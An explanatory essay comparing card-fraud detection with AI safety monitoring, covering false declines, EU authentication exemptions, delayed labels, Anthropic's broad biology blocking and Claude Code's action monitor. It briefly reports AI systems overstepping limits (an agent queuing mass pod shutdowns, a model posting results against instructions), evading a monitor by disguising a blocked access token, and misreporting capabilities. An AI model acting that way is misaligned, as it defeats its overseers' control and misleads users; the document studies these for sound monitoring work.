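The best-known figures on false declines come from industry. A 2015 report by Javelin Strategy & Research put the value of wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion, against $9 billion of card fraud. The comparison overstates the losses from false declines, because many of those buyers presumably paid another way, and a shop that does lose a sale loses only the profit. The same report found that after a decline, 26% of shoppers bought less from the merchant and 32% stopped buying there.

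Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, had better data, from the Spanish bank BBVA. They tested a new model on 1.85 million past payments and compared it with the risk scores that the bank's own system had given. The new model also used each card's history. They first set the thresholds so that both systems caught about 89% of frauds, then tried a second threshold for the new model:

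| | Bank's system | New model, first threshold | New model, weighted by amount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest payments flagged | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Frauds missed | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false declines | €319,000 | €39,000 | €184,000 |
| Cost of missed frauds | €125,000 | €639,000 | €72,000 |
| Total cost | €445,000 | €678,000 | €255,000 |

At the first threshold, the new model cut false positives by 81% but would have cost the bank more overall. It missed only about 500 more frauds, but the average amount of a missed fraud rose from €26 to €122. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each payment's fraud score by its amount before applying the threshold. Some false positives returned, but there were still 54% fewer than with the bank's system, and the total cost fell by about €190,000.

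The euro figures count only the bank's lost fees as the cost of a false decline. Wedge and colleagues assume that half of the wrongly declined payments never go through on the card, and that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on those. Wrongly declining a €100 payment therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average, while missing a €100 fraud costs it €100. The bank's system flagged about €36.5 million of legitimate payments, which on these assumptions cost the bank only €319,000.

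The shop and its customer bear most of the damage from a false decline. If the shop makes 20% on each sale and loses half of the sales that are falsely declined, a €100 false decline costs it €10 on average, about eleven times the bank's loss. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore decline too much. For severe harms, an AI company has the opposite incentive, to intervene too little, because outsiders bear most of the harm.

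The test replayed old payments. Every card in it had been used fraudulently at least once, so about 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, roughly 150 times the European average for cards. Both systems would have much lower precision in ordinary traffic.

### When a European provider may skip the extra proof

European law links a payment provider's freedom to skip the extra proof to its record on fraud. For online payments, providers normally have to use strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets a provider exempt payments that its monitor rates as low-risk. The largest payment it may exempt depends on its fraud rate for remote card payments:

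| Provider's fraud rate is at or below | Largest exempt payment |
|---:|---:|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

The fraud rate is the value of the provider's fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days divided by the value of all its remote card payments. The provider has to include stolen money that it later recovers. It also has to include payments that went through strong authentication, not just the exempt ones. Auditors check the calculation.

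Even a provider with a good record must score every payment, and it can't exempt a payment if it finds, for example, unusual spending, signs of malware or an abnormal location.

Suppose a provider has a fraud rate of 0.05%, which lets it exempt payments of up to €250. It can let the €80 headphones through without a code, but it must require one for a €300 coat. If its rate rises to 0.08%, it must tell the regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, its limit drops to €100. It can return to the €250 limit after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

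According to the EBA, a provider that learns of a fraud after the quarter has ended must reassess that quarter's fraud rate and give up the exemption if the new rate requires it. Either the buyer's bank or the shop's provider may use the exemption, based on its own fraud rate, and which one uses it affects who is liable for fraud. For card payments, the EBA says that the buyer's bank makes the final decision on whether to apply the exemption.

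Payments of up to €30 can skip strong authentication regardless of the provider's fraud rate. But the payments since the last authentication must either total no more than €100 or number no more than five, so a thief can't keep making small payments indefinitely.

These rules have applied since September 2019. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported on 2 November that a new EU Payment Services Regulation was not yet law. The Council of the EU had adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but Parliament had still to vote. In April, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expected the regulation to apply from the first half of 2028, 21 months after entering into force. That assumed adoption in spring 2026, so autumn 2028 now looks like the earliest realistic date.

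Asking for extra proof of identity works best against a thief who has only the card number. According to Neopay's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, the EBA and ECB found that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to prevent, but that criminals increasingly manipulate account holders into paying them. A code proves that the customer is present, but a customer who has been deceived can enter it without understanding what the payment is for.

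### What an AI version would have to measure

A similar rule for AI agents could let them act without asking when the possible damage is below a set limit, and lower that limit if their record got worse. This is an inference, since the European regulation does not cover AI. Claude Code already applies part of such a rule. It lets edits inside the project folder skip the monitor because the user can reverse them, but it doesn't narrow this exemption when the agent makes more mistakes.

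The hardest part would be counting the failures. A bank learns about much of its missed fraud from cardholders, so a worse monitor raises its recorded fraud rate. If an AI company counted only the harm its monitor caught, a worse monitor would give it a better record and more freedom. The company would need another source for the count, such as experts who check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed.

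To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.13% of actions were harmful, the experts would have to check a sample of about 2,300 and find none harmful. For 0.01%, they would have to check about 30,000. Because the European rate measures money, one €5,000 fraud counts as much as a hundred €50 frauds. An AI company would need a comparable scale that gives more weight to deleting a production database than to overwriting a scratch file.

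The company would also have to include actions that users approved themselves, just as the European rate includes authenticated payments. Otherwise nobody could tell whether skipping the question had led to more harm. The company would have to revise old figures when harm came to light later, and let outside auditors check them.

Even then, the rule would suit only fairly frequent failures that someone can repair. A provider can exceed the limit for a quarter, refund its customers and improve. But a single failure that gives someone help with a biological weapon could be a disaster, and a good record over 90 days would show very little about the risk of such a failure.

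### The responses open to an AI company

AI companies use at least five responses, and they differ in which harms they can still prevent:

| Response | Harm it can still prevent | Cost if the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Harm that depends on this answer | The user gets nothing |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Harm that needs the stronger model's abilities | The user gets a weaker answer |
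| Deny one action | Damage from that action | The agent usually has to try again |
| Ask the user | Actions the user does not want, if the user reads the question | An interruption |
| Review afterwards | Repeated or continuing harm | A reviewer's time |

Asking the user about a flagged output doesn't help if the user wants the harm, and reviewing it afterwards is too late if the AI has already deleted a database that has no backup. A company therefore has to choose a response for each kind of harm, and the cost of false positives depends heavily on which response it chooses.

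### Fallback and the safety margin

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented example of a company deliberately accepting many false positives. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to the model. In its apps, it sent the blocked requests to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the company's tests indicated it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial requests are also hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Skilled attackers know this and can disguise a dangerous request as ordinary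 research.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to block nearly all of biology. Making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, whereas the broad block let programmers and other users have it immediately. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biology users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

Anthropic describes the extra blocking as a safety margin. It sets the boundary well within the range of harmless requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic explains that the margin for this model was larger than for earlier ones. To let fewer high-risk security requests through, it blocks a large fraction of low-risk ones that it doesn't consider very concerning.

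The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. In a much broader set of tests by Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8.

The same article shows how much a fallback can help honest users. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. The safeguards must therefore have flagged at least 37% of the questions in an ordinary science test, but Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered most of those correctly. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API got an outright refusal unless they had switched the fallback on.

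A fallback can also be hard to notice. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Honest users who don't notice the switch may rely on an answer because they believe it came from the stronger model.

Switching a flagged request to a weaker model prevents only the harm that requires the stronger one. It works for Fable 5 because the fallback model can't give an attacker as much help with biology. It wouldn't prevent harm that the weaker model could also help cause, so that model needs its own safeguards. The protection from switching may shrink as fallback models improve.

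### The August rewrite

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now get Fable 5's help interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

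The 85% reduction measures how much less often the system interrupted people, but it doesn't measure how much protection remained. Suppose 1,000 requests a day fell back before the change, and ten of them were dangerous. Afterwards, 150 would fall back. Those might include all ten dangerous requests or only five, and the reduction would be 85% either way.

Anthropic published no miss rate for either version. It says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for research content that is harmful or dual-use (usable for either good or harmful ends). The miss rates matter because a company can cut false positives by building a better classifier or by raising the threshold, which also increases misses. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible given how broad the original block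 was, but confirming it would require the miss rates before and after the change.

### Verified access

Better rules can't separate two people who send the same request for different reasons. Anthropic makes this point about cybersecurity, where a tester hired by a company to break into its systems takes many of the same steps as a criminal. The difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Anthropic expects to block such requests to Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

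Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic has begun giving life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

Verification resembles a payment firm's request for more proof, because both add evidence about the person that the purchase or prompt doesn't contain. But a buyer proves who they are during the purchase, while a scientist does it once, before making any requests. The exemption for trusted payees in European payment law is a closer match. A customer uses strong authentication to add a payee, such as a landlord, to a trusted list, and later payments to that payee can go through without repeating it.

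A user's verified status is weaker evidence that an AI request is safe than a familiar payee is that a payment is legitimate. A tenant pays the same landlord every month, but a verified scientist can ask for something new every day, and a credential confirms identity, not intent. Criminals have also stolen the keys to other customers' AI accounts, and a key that unlocks more dangerous help would be more valuable to steal. A provider that relaxes its blocking for verified users therefore has good reason to review their use afterwards.

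### Denying one action

A monitor can respond more narrowly to an agent by blocking one command and letting the rest of the task continue. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach. Anthropic says this makes false positives survivable.

The monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. In a long session with 200 harmless commands, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be about 55% if the mistakes were independent. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail unnecessarily. If the agent can try again after a block, the same mistakes lead to only a few retries.

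Denying an action can prevent irreversible damage if the monitor flags it before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which the agent was about to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's computing cluster runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

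A weakness of blocking a single action is that the agent keeps running and may still try to finish its task. OpenAI's long-running model disguised an access token after the token triggered a block. Claude Code limits this risk by bringing in the user after repeated blocks. Explaining a block is also safer with an overeager agent than with a hostile user, who could use the explanation to avoid the next one.

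Anthropic has added a category of actions that the monitor is designed never to approve, including sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Asking the user

Letting a person decide instead works badly when they are asked often and nearly always say yes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's more recent figures. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which may mean that people pay more attention to one large question than to many small ones. But users may also reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because it is dangerous.

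Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch off the protection. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off its prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Too many false alarms can therefore cause misses, because the check no longer runs when a dangerous command arrives.

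Anthropic tested how well people catch such commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its monitor. The full comparison follows from the totals it published:

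| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through. Asking people about every command the monitor approved would therefore have interrupted them often while barely improving safety.

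The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The monitor's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the likely explanation, but the testers who got through 50 requests may instead have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, and paid participants may care mostly about finishing. An engineer with access to a company's live database would probably read more carefully. The dangerous commands were also obvious, and in an earlier, much smaller test on real overeager actions, the monitor missed 17%.

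The study also reports no false positive rate. A monitor that blocked every command would have stopped 100% of the dangerous ones, so the 89% is impressive only alongside the low false positive rate that Anthropic measured separately.

Still, these limits are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is strong evidence against relying on a person to approve hundreds of routine commands, but much weaker evidence about one careful decision on an important change.

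Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from real projects, which answers one objection to the study, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, the figures also don't measure how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

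The results suggest that it is better to ask people rarely, as auto mode does. They are more likely to think carefully about a question that comes once a day than about the fiftieth in an hour.

### Reviewing afterwards

A monitor can also let a session continue and report on it later, as OpenAI's does for its internal coding agents. OpenAI said in 2026 that the monitor read 99.9% of the agents' coding traffic and that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A false positive takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the engineer's work, so the company can investigate suspicions too weak to justify stopping the work.

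Even a response within half an hour comes too late to prevent some harms. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub against instructions, the company quickly closed the post. By then, several participants in the public contest had used the method in their own entries. A series of later record-setting entries also cited the post. The leak did little damage because it concerned a faster way to train a small language model. If the model had published a customer's data, deleting the post would not have made the data private again.

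Later review is more useful for preventing the next failure than for stopping the one under review. A late fraud score can still stop a thief's next purchase, and an AI company can similarly close an account or withdraw a model. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI suspended access to it, turned the failures into tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

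OpenAI also concluded that later review was not enough for this model, and added the monitor that can pause a session while it is running. A false flag then delays the task instead of ending it. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Anthropic followed the same order with biology, starting with too many false positives and reducing them as evidence came in.

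OpenAI says it reduced the interruptions without weakening the safeguards, but it has not published the number of interruptions or the miss rate, either before or after the change. It also reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because only a limited group was using the model and OpenAI would have had nothing to report if its monitor missed a circumvention.

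## Learning which outputs were really harmful

To judge whether a threshold or a response is working, an AI company has to find out which outputs were really harmful. Banks learn which payments were fraudulent from investigators, who check a few suspicious payments almost at once, and from cardholders, who dispute others weeks later. AI companies can also have investigators check suspicious outputs, but they have very little that resembles cardholder disputes, so they need other ways to find the harmful outputs their monitors missed.

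### Quick verdicts and late disputes

An investigator's call to a cardholder gives the bank a label, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent or legitimate. These labels are recent, but there are few of them, and they cover only payments the monitor flagged as suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume in their tests that investigators can check 100 cards a day. With a good monitor, half or more of the checked payments may be frauds, compared with about 0.2% of all payments in their data.

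The remaining payments get their labels only when the waiting period for disputes ends. As Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues explain in an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, investigators typically assume that customers will report any missed fraud within that period. But the EU's payment services directive gives customers up to 13 months after the debit to report a problem, provided they do so without undue delay once they know of it (see the article on *Notification and rectification of unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment transactions*). A payment labelled "honest" after a week or a month may therefore still turn out to be fraudulent.

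A longer wait gives more accurate labels but older ones, and the frauds in them may no longer resemble current frauds.

### One classifier for each source

Training one model on both kinds of label is simplest, but it gives the investigators' verdicts almost no influence. The larger of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' two data sets has about 180,000 payments a day. At that rate, eight days of late labels would outnumber fifteen days of verdicts on 100 cards a day by roughly a thousand to one.

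Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead keep the two kinds apart:

1. Train one classifier only on the investigators' verdicts from the last 15 days.
2. Train another only on payments whose waiting period is over. In the main test the wait is seven days, and the classifier learns from eight days of payments.
3. Score each new payment with both classifiers and combine the results.
4. Send the riskiest cards to the investigators, and add their verdicts to the data for step 1.

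The combination is a weighted average:

final score = α × score from verdicts + (1 − α) × score from late labels

They set α to 0.5, so a payment that scores 0.9 on one classifier and 0.3 on the other gets 0.6. Only the very highest combined scores lead to a call, so a payment normally needs a high score from both classifiers.

The test used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. The records already contained the outcomes, so the researchers imitated the investigators by revealing, each day, only the labels of the cards that a method had chosen. Keeping the labels apart produced more precise alerts than pooling them in both data sets. To see how each method coped with sudden change, the researchers also joined payments from two non-consecutive months. Precision fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with late labels alone. Equal weights were hard to improve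 on, since the best α for each day, chosen in hindsight, averaged about 0.52.

The classifier trained only on verdicts also beat the pooled model at choosing which cards to check. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments, because it had learned from very few ordinary ones.

That weakness matters for AI because a company whose staff review flagged outputs gets quick verdicts on those outputs but no later labels for the rest. If it trained its monitor only on those verdicts, the monitor might become good at sorting suspicious outputs but remain poor at noticing harm in outputs that nobody reviewed.

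### Correcting for what the monitor chose

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that were unlikely to enter it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' verdicts, and the alerts became less precise. The payments that looked most fraudulent were the most likely to enter the sample, so the correction gave them the least weight. The correction worked when they drew the sample at random from payments above €500, where selection depended on the amount and not on how fraudulent a payment looked.

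Investigators could supply a better sample by calling some cardholders at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore such requests, since each random call replaces one about a risky payment. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, agree that a real system can't practically choose all its checks at random. They consider using part of the daily budget for exploration and the rest for the riskiest payments. If a bank made ten of its 100 daily calls at random, at a fraud rate of 0.2% they would find one fraud every 50 days on average.

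### Payments that never show their outcome

Blocked payments are harder to label than unchecked ones. A payment the company allows eventually gets a label, but the company never learns whether a payment it blocked would have led to a dispute. This is called the selective labels problem, because the company's own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe.

Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud monitoring, describes how blocking payments can spoil a monitor that works well at first. A firm trains a model on nine months of payments, leaves 60 days for disputes to arrive, and starts blocking every payment with a score above 50. A year later it repeats the same procedure and gets a much worse model. The first model has been blocking the most obvious frauds, so those payments have no outcomes and the second model can't learn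 from them. Manapat says that changes in criminals' methods, which people tend to blame, don't explain such a large drop in performance.

The firm also can't measure its precision, because a blocked customer and a blocked thief look the same in the records.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

The remedy that Manapat describes is to release a small share of the would-be blocks at random and wait to see what happens. In his example, with invented figures, the firm receives a million payments and releases 5% of those that score above 50:

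| | Payments | Fraudulent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score below 50, allowed | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50, released at random | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Score above 50, blocked | 95,000 | Unknown |

Four in five of the released payments were fraudulent, so the monitor's precision is about 80%. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so the 4,000 frauds among them represent about 80,000. The monitor caught about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Without multiplying by 20, the firm would calculate recall as 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%. The firm uses the same weights when it trains the next model, to make up for the frauds missing from the data.

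Releasing all blocked payments at the same rate wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. It is better to release many payments just above the threshold and very few near the top, and to weight each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release, so that a payment with a one in five chance counts as five. Manapat imagines a risk team granting a budget of $10,000 a month for the fraud this lets through, which the firm should spend on the payments it is least certain about.

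Very small chances of release make the estimates unstable. If the firm releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000, and measured recall can jump when one enters or leaves the 90-day window. The arithmetic also assumes that events are independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so the firm should release or block each checkout session as a whole.

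### Why AI companies can't release severe harms

In the AI service with 10 million outputs a day, the monitor flags 90 harmful ones. Releasing 5% of them would mean knowingly sending out four or five harmful answers a day. At the assumed cost of $1 million per miss, the experiment would cost about $4.5 million a day, and most of that cost would fall on people who never agreed to take part.

The company would also learn less from releasing an answer than a payment firm learns from releasing a payment, which the cardholder then disputes or lets stand. A user who receives an answer about nerve agents is unlikely to report what they did with it, so an expert would still have to read the exchange to judge the danger, and could do so just as well if the company had never sent the answer.

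Releasing blocked outputs at random is more reasonable when the possible harm is mild and its results are visible. A company could let through a few blocked commands that users can easily undo, then record how often users undo them.

For severe harms, one substitute is to have experts grade blocked items. If the system stopped the request before the model wrote anything, the company can have the model write the answer in private. Experts can then estimate what share of the blocks was justified. They can judge how much an answer would help an attacker, but not whether the user was an attacker.

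Shadow deployment helps when a company is replacing a monitor, because reviewers can read the outputs on which the old and new monitors disagree. The method adds no danger, but reviewers learn nothing from it about attacks that both monitors miss.

Planted tests can measure those misses because the company creates the harmful cases and so knows which ones they are. For example, Anthropic created artificial data thefts for Claude Code that posted sensitive data to websites, pushed code to untrusted servers, or hid passwords in web addresses. Many also disguised what they were doing. The monitor missed a much smaller share of these than of real overeager actions. This gap shows that recall on planted attacks is a poor guide to recall on other failures. It doesn't prove that the artificial cases were too easy, because the two groups are different kinds of failure.

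### Who pays for fraud and who reports it

Payment firms get so many labels largely because someone loses money and can recover it by complaining. The European Banking Authority's *Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions* sets out the EU rule that the provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) shows how strong this right is. A Polish bank's customer was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. She told the bank the next day, but it refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court ruled in October that the bank has to refund her first. The bank may then try to recover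 the money, but it has to prove that she was grossly negligent.

Customers also have a reason to report quickly. In an earlier ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that a customer whose card is lost, stolen or misused can lose the refund by delaying the report deliberately or through gross negligence.

Stripe's model learns from the payments that businesses mark as fraudulent. Businesses have their own reasons to mark them. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a business that uses Stripe is ultimately responsible for the payments it accepts, including those that customers later dispute.

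Victims have less incentive to report fraud when they expect to bear the loss themselves. The ECB reports that users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in Europe in 2024, more than twice their share for cards. In the United States, cardholders' share of debit card fraud losses rose from less than 2% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Hayashi (2026) of the Kansas City Fed finds that cardholders' losses have grown relative to spending both online and in person. These figures don't measure how often people report fraud, but if people come to think reporting is pointless, fraud monitors will have fewer true labels to learn from.

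A dispute is strong evidence of fraud but not proof, because the right to a refund can tempt a customer to dispute a genuine payment. The EU rule therefore lets the bank withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

### AI harms that somebody notices

Some AI failures have victims much like a defrauded cardholder, and others have none who could report anything useful. The table is an inference from how each harm would reach people:

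| Harm | Who suffers | Do they notice? | Do they tell the AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a user's files | The user | Usually soon | Often, to get help |
| Thief uses a stolen API key | The account's owner | When the bill arrives | Yes, to dispute the charges |
| Agent leaks private data | The user or their customers | Often not | Perhaps after an investigation |
| Model gives a wrong dose | The patient | They may blame the illness | Rarely |
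| Model helps to write a scam | A stranger | They notice the loss, not the AI | No |
| Model helps with a weapon | Many strangers | Only after an attack | No |

The owner of a stolen key gets a bill for use they don't recognise, much as a cardholder does.

An AI company could create something like a chargeback by compensating users when an agent does damage they had not authorised. Users would then have a reason to report the damage and describe it carefully. Some would make false claims, so the company would need good records of what each user had allowed, much as European banks have to prove that a customer authenticated a disputed payment. Compensation would produce no labels for scams and weapons, because the people harmed are not the company's customers and don't know that its model was involved.

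### Users' reactions as evidence

Many users who would never file a report still react in ways that show something has gone wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to find failures it had not thought to test for.

The method uses reasoning models as judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings permit it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The judge then assesses whether anything ChatGPT did might have caused the change, quotes the evidence, and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Other steps group the findings into common themes. The analysis happens after the conversation, so it can't protect that user.

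In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's report. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours.

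Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges also found known differences between models without being told what to look for, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. On a test set with severity ratings from human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, which was better than o1.

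"Twice as likely" makes the signal useful for deciding what to read, but it leaves most failures elsewhere. Suppose the mood gets worse in 5% of conversations. Those conversations would contain only about 10% of all the violations:

(0.05 × 2) ÷ (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 9.5%

The other 90% would be in conversations where the user seemed content. Sheahan also doesn't say who identified the violations behind this figure. If a model did, and users' anger made it more likely to label outputs as violations, the true ratio would be lower.

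A more serious problem is that the judge can miss a harmful answer when the user is pleased with it. In one of Sheahan's examples, a possible romance scam, the user had ChatGPT polish a message asking someone for a gift card. The judge flagged the conversation only because the message was full of distress, which it wrongly attributed to the user. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The judge would have had no such signal from a calmer scam message, or from a user who was happy with help on a weapon.

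A user can also be upset by a correct refusal or pleased by flattery. OpenAI uses users' mood only to decide which conversations to examine, and doesn't train its models to improve that mood. If it did, the models might learn to keep users cheerful while still making the same mistakes, and mood would lose its value as a signal.

### What 52 incidents can show

Even when a company has true labels, it may have too few for a precise estimate. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's monitor comes from 52 real overeager actions, so the monitor missed about nine of them (9 ÷ 52 = 17.3%). The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true miss rates that fit this result reasonably well. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence:

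centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The interval for the monitor's miss rate is centred on 19.6% and extends 10.2 percentage points either side, from about 9% to 30%. The monitor might miss anywhere from one dangerous action in eleven to nearly one in three. Narrowing the interval to about three points either side would take some 600 incidents.

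Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Suppose a new version of the monitor catches four of the nine missed actions and loses none that the old version caught. The miss rate falls from 17% to 10%. But even if the two versions were equally good, all four actions on which they differ would favour the same version one time in eight by chance.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in how the cases were selected. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the monitor may also be worse at catching. The interval for the planted data thefts is much narrower, from about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to artificial thefts.

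False positives are much easier to measure than misses. The monitor blocked about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary commands, and one person could check them all in an afternoon. Finding its misses would mean reading the other 9,960 or so.

### Finding one harmful output in 100,000

Random review becomes very expensive when harm is rare. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read 100,000 to expect a single harmful one, and there is still a 37% chance that they will find none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 and find nothing harmful. The figure comes from asking how many outputs make a clean result unlikely if the rate really is that high:

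(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

Reading 300,000 outputs at one minute each would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work. Measuring recall would take far longer because it requires many harmful cases. To find 50, reviewers would have to read about 5 million outputs.

Fraud is more common. According to Stripe, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so a random sample of 50,000 payments would contain about 50 frauds. Cardholders would identify many of them without any work from the reviewers.

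A company can save effort by reviewing more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold. In the example service, about ten harmful outputs a day pass the monitor among nearly 10 million. If five of them are in the 100,000 passed outputs with the highest scores, reviewers who sample from that group will find, on average, one harmful output in every 20,000, instead of one in a million. They still need to sample some low-scoring outputs, or they will never discover an attack that the monitor rates as completely safe. Each harmful output they find among these will carry a very large weight, as with Manapat's released payments, so the estimate will be unstable.

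### Letting another model do the grading

A language model can read 300,000 outputs far more cheaply than people can, but people need to check its verdicts. If the model wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, it will flag about 300 harmless outputs along with the three truly harmful ones. A company that counted every flagged output as harmful would overestimate the rate of harm a hundredfold. People can read 303 outputs in a day, so this problem is manageable.

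The grader's misses are harder to deal with, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. Suppose there are 100 harmful outputs, of which the monitor catches 80. The table compares two graders that each recognise most of the harm:

| | Grader with unrelated mistakes | Grader with shared mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognises, of the 80 caught | 72 | 75 |
| Recognises, of the 20 missed | 18 | 5 |
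| Measured recall | 72 ÷ 90 = 80% | 75 ÷ 80 = 94% |

The first grader misses a tenth of the harm but still gives the right recall. The second makes the monitor look much better than it is, because the grader usually misses the same disguised outputs that the monitor missed. Collecting more outputs would not correct this error.

A monitor and a grader are likely to make the same mistakes when they are similar models reading the same text, like the two language models that Cunningham and colleagues compared. In Sheahan's test, stronger judges agreed better with human experts overall, but the expert ratings don't show whether a judge misses the same cases as a particular monitor.

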